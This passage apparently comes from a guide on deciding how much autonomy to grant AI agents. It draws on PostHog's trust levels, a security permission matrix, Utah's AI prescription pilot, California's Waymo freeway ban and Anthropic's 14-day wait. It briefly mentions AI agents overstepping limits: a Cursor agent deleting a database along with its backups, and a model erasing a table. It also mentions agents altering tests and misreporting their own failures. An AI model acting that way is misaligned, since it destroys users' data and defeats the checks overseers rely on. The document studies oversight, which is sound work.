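Some teams avoid estimating p by setting rules for each kind of task. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, argues that how far to trust an agent "has nothing to do with the model". Yoon compares trusting agents more because models have improved to skipping a seatbelt because the car is nicer. The guide uses only two questions, which are whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo:

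| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Level 3: the agent works alone | Level 2: the agent does the work, but it has to pass a final safety check |
| Hard to check | Level 1: the agent drafts and a person judges the result | Level 0: the agent only assists |

One PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the parser that handles every query at the company. The engineer barely read the code, because a program could check the results. But a mistake would have affected every customer, so PostHog ran the new parser in shadow mode (on live traffic, without relying on its output) before switching over in stages. Another engineer had to change an assumption built into every feature flag (a switch that turns a piece of code on or off for customers). Automated tests couldn't easily check that change, so the engineer did the risky part by hand and gave agents the routine follow-up.

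Teams can also make a task eligible for a higher level by splitting it into smaller pieces, restricting the agent's credentials or putting the new code behind a feature flag. At the shop, a text fix that the team can switch off in seconds could be Level 3, while a migration that rewrites the orders table would be Level 2 at most.

A task-based rule is useful before the team has any record of a model's performance, and it remains useful after the model is updated. It also fits the finding in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the task explained far more of the variation in outcomes than the model did, though that study measured success and not serious harm.

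The rule mostly ignores p, however. Good checks raise d and an easy way to undo mistakes lowers L, but the average loss that gets past the checks is p × (1 − d) × L, which also depends on how often the model fails. Suppose model A makes a harmful mistake in one job in 1,000 and model B in one job in 5,000:

| Kind of job | Average loss per job with A | Average loss per job with B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks catch 95% of mistakes, and each miss costs $100 | $0.005 | $0.001 |
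| Checks catch 20% of mistakes, and each miss costs $50,000 | $40 | $8 |

The choice of model hardly matters for the first kind of job but matters a great deal for the second. Under PostHog's rule, a person would keep control of the second kind and the agent would only help. That is often sensible, but a person who relies on hard-to-check advice still depends on the quality of the model that gave it.

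A model's behaviour can also change how easy a task is to check or undo. Tests make work easy to check only if the agent doesn't alter them, and backups make mistakes easy to undo only if the agent can't destroy them. The Cursor agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database. Yoon also expects better models to take over more of the checking that now needs human judgement, so even in that guide the right level of autonomy depends partly on the models available.

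The shop team could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum level of autonomy for each task, then using evidence about each model to decide whether it gets that level. Both models might then fix product pages alone. If only B had reliably left forbidden tables untouched in the team's tests, only B could prepare migrations, and a developer would still approve them.

### Giving each permission an owner and an expiry date

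Permissions tend to outlast the reasons for granting them, especially if nobody wrote those reasons down. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes that security teams keep one table of what their AI agents may do, with a row for each workflow in which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. It cites a survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

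Each row records how much autonomy the agent has for each kind of action, who is responsible for it, and where a person can approve, override or roll back what the agent does. It also records what harm remains possible and what would prompt a review of the decision. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. It can safely read every mailbox, but it could permanently delete a legitimate message by mistake, so reading and deleting need separate permissions.

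Zeltser wrote the matrix for security work but intends the columns to work elsewhere too. The shop's row for overnight fixes might look like this:

| Decision | Shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reads, edits and tests code alone; releases fixes alone if they are behind a feature flag; needs approval for migrations; never deletes orders |
| Accountable person | The lead developer |
| Gate | The developer on duty reviews the night's releases at 8 a.m. and can switch any of them off |
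| Residual risk | Wrong prices or refunds for up to one night, with a cap on automatic refunds |
| Re-evaluation trigger | A new model version, wider permissions or any serious failure; expires after 90 days in any case |

If everyone forgets about a permission with an expiry date, the agent loses it until somebody decides to renew it, rather than keeping it indefinitely. The team has to build the date into its permission settings, because a date written only in a document won't stop an agent. Even then, an owner can renew a permission every 90 days without looking at any new evidence, just as a reviewer can approve prompts without reading them.

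Popular harnesses change so often that a row reopened with every release would rarely stay settled. The team could instead rerun a short set of automated tests after each release, and reconsider the row only if the tests fail, the model changes or the release affects permissions.

### Utah's staged approval of AI prescription renewals

Outside software, some regulators grant autonomy in stages. In Utah, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions under an agreement that the state and the company signed in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

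| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement counts 250 patients in total, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by *JAMA Health Forum*. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system renews that class by itself. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also reports 250 prescriptions per group and says Doctronic set the requirement. Doctronic may have adopted a stricter rule than the agreement requires.

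The difference matters because the system covers about 190 drugs. If doctors found no harmful decisions among 250 patients, the upper limit on the rate of harmful decisions would be about 1 in 83. A system that made a harmful decision for 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of passing. If doctors found no harmful decisions among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would fall to about 1 in 417.

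Those limits are averages over every drug. The list includes vitamin D, but also blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake could cause a serious bleed or a stroke. If 2% of the patients took a blood thinner, Phase 1 would include only five such patients, and five clean cases can't rule out a failure rate of 45%. Under the version in the news reports, doctors would check 250 prescriptions for blood thinners before the system renewed any alone, and 250 clean cases would put the limit for that class at 1.2%.

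The spot checks in Phase 3 would also be slow to reveal a rare problem. If the system made 10,000 renewals a month and ten were harmful, checking 5% of them would give a 40% chance of including at least one harmful renewal, and checking 10% would give a 65% chance. The reviewing doctor would still have to recognise the mistake.

The results so far are not clean if every disagreement counts as a failure. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the system referred the other 28% to a doctor. If those rates continued into Phase 2, about 65 of its 1,000 patients would get a renewal before a doctor reviewed it and disagreed.

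An AI can disagree with a doctor without causing harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But the reviewers are Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

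Doctronic's proposal cites an earlier study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. In the pilot, which tested different work, agreement was 91%. Although the two studies measured agreement in different ways, the gap is a good reason to test a system on the exact job it will do.

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. As written, the system moves from one phase to the next when it has handled enough patients. The state can still end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the agreement lasts only 12 months unless the state grants a single extension.

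The agreement also limits risk by barring the system from starting new prescriptions, changing a treatment or renewing controlled substances, and by letting patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor at any point. It is less strict about who is responsible for mistakes. A Doctronic doctor will still be the named prescriber in the later phases, according to Drug Topics (2026). The state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being named on renewals that the AI decides, but patients keep their right to sue.

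The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. It recommended suspending the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill in the first phase, and described such agreements as controlled tests. This review addresses the concern for the first phase but not for later ones. The board also warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years, a harm that might not appear until long after a doctor had reviewed the renewal.

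The shop team could copy the stages and add pass marks. For example, a developer might approve the first 50 overnight releases in advance, review each of the next 250 the following morning, and then check one in ten. The team would decide beforehand to move the agent back a stage after any wrong charge to a customer.

### Withdrawing autonomy after a specific failure

A regulator can withdraw part of a system's autonomy even if the system has a good overall record. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred those cars from the state's freeways.

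California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways after two incidents, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

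The mileage record can be sound and the ban still reasonable, because the record averages over all conditions. If one mile in 100,000 runs past a closed work zone, 270 million miles include only 2,700 such miles. Cars could make mistakes on many of those miles without much effect on the overall crash rate, especially if nobody got hurt. Waymo had also offered freeway rides in only some of its 15 metropolitan areas, so the overall figure is weak evidence about freeways.

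The incidents also suggested a shared cause. Three cars entered the same closure, and the same software would probably make the same mistake at the next one. Repeated failures after corrective action are also evidence about the company, because they show that its repairs didn't work.

The DMV changed Waymo's permit instead of revoking it, so the cars were banned from freeways but continued to drive on city streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction applies to Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its commercial one, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo therefore can't gather evidence on the state's freeways without a driver, and has to use other means, such as closed courses, to show that it has fixed the problem. Waymo itself paused freeway rides in its other markets, its second such pause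 of the year.

Withdrawing autonomy can also cause harm. If Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers on freeways, the ban could increase injuries by moving passengers into cars driven by people. The DMV had to weigh that possibility against a known fault that could kill a road worker.

A team shouldn't wait for a statistically convincing number of disasters before it withdraws a permission, because even one can be strong evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose the team thinks there is a 90% chance that a model causes a disaster once in 10,000 sessions and a 10% chance that it causes one once in 100. If the next 100 sessions are all clean, the probability that the model is the more dangerous kind falls from 10% to 4%. If at least one of them ends in disaster, that probability rises to 88%.

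If model A erased a table, the team could follow the DMV's example by removing A's access to databases but letting it keep writing tests. The team should also check whether the harness would have let B do the same. To restore A's access, the team would need evidence about the conditions that caused the failure, such as repeated runs of the same migration in a copy of the shop, rather than another 500 clean sessions of text changes.

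### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Some rules withhold autonomy for a fixed time even if nothing has gone wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

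A waiting period prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

Like PostHog's rule, the wait depends on the task, since it restricts one use that Anthropic considers especially risky. It also gives staff time to collect evidence. If they ran 10,000 sessions a day on permitted work, two weeks without a disaster would put the upper limit on the disaster rate at about 1 in 47,000 sessions. But those sessions would reveal little about a model that behaves well only under familiar conditions, and a fixed wait can end without the model having passed any test.

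The obvious criticism is that 14 days is short. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. A company that waits when its rivals don't may fall behind them, which is part of Amodei's case for a law.

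*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts from a model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In these forecasts, keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

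Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice, but wants a wait of more than 90 days and an international agreement to slow down. The forecasts are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait also assume that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. If a company could decide for itself which models advance the frontier, it could make many small improvements without waiting.

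### Evidence for treating two models differently

To give model B more freedom than model A, the shop team needs evidence of a difference that matters for the permission in question. Several kinds of evidence could provide it, and some stay useful for longer than others:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it costs | When a new version makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched trials on the team's own tasks | Giving one model more of the kinds of work in the trial, though a small trial says little about rare disasters | About 20 hours of grading for 40 tickets and two models, at 15 minutes per fix | Immediately, but the team can rerun the same tickets |
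| Failures graded by severity | Keeping a model away from work where its failures do serious harm, even if it fails less often overall | Time to investigate each failure and to count comparable sessions for both models | The rates go stale immediately, but old failures remain useful as tests |
| How often each model reports its own failures | Relying more on one model's account of the night's work and checking less of it | Writing tasks that the models can't finish, then checking every result by hand | Immediately, because retraining can change how a model reports its work |
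| Independent review | Avoiding a model with serious problems that customers couldn't find themselves, though it seldom ranks models for ordinary coding | Little if the review is public; a private one is expensive and may need the developer's help | When the team adopts a version the review didn't cover; METR's October review concerned models from July |
| Limits on damage | More autonomy for any model that stays within them; they favour one model only if the other is more likely to get round them | Engineering time, practice at restoring backups, and some useful work the agent can no longer do | Usually not at once, but the team should test them again with a more capable model |

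A test of honest reporting could be fairly small. The team might give each model 50 tickets that are impossible to complete, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. If A admitted failure on 35 of them and B on 47, that would be good evidence that B's reports are more reliable on such tickets, since two equally honest models would show a gap that large in less than 1% of tests. This result would justify spending less time reviewing B's fixes when they look successful, but it wouldn't justify giving B access to the orders table.

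Accounting for severity can reverse a ranking based on the number of failures. In the example from the start, A's 20 failures per 1,000 tasks, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, cost about $1,000, while one of B's two failures erases the orders table and costs $50,000. On these figures, A is the better choice for the overnight job.

Limits on damage can reverse the ranking again. If the agent's account has no permission to delete orders, B's worst failure causes only an error message and perhaps another half hour of work. B's two failures then cost about $100 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $1,000 for A's, and B becomes the better choice.
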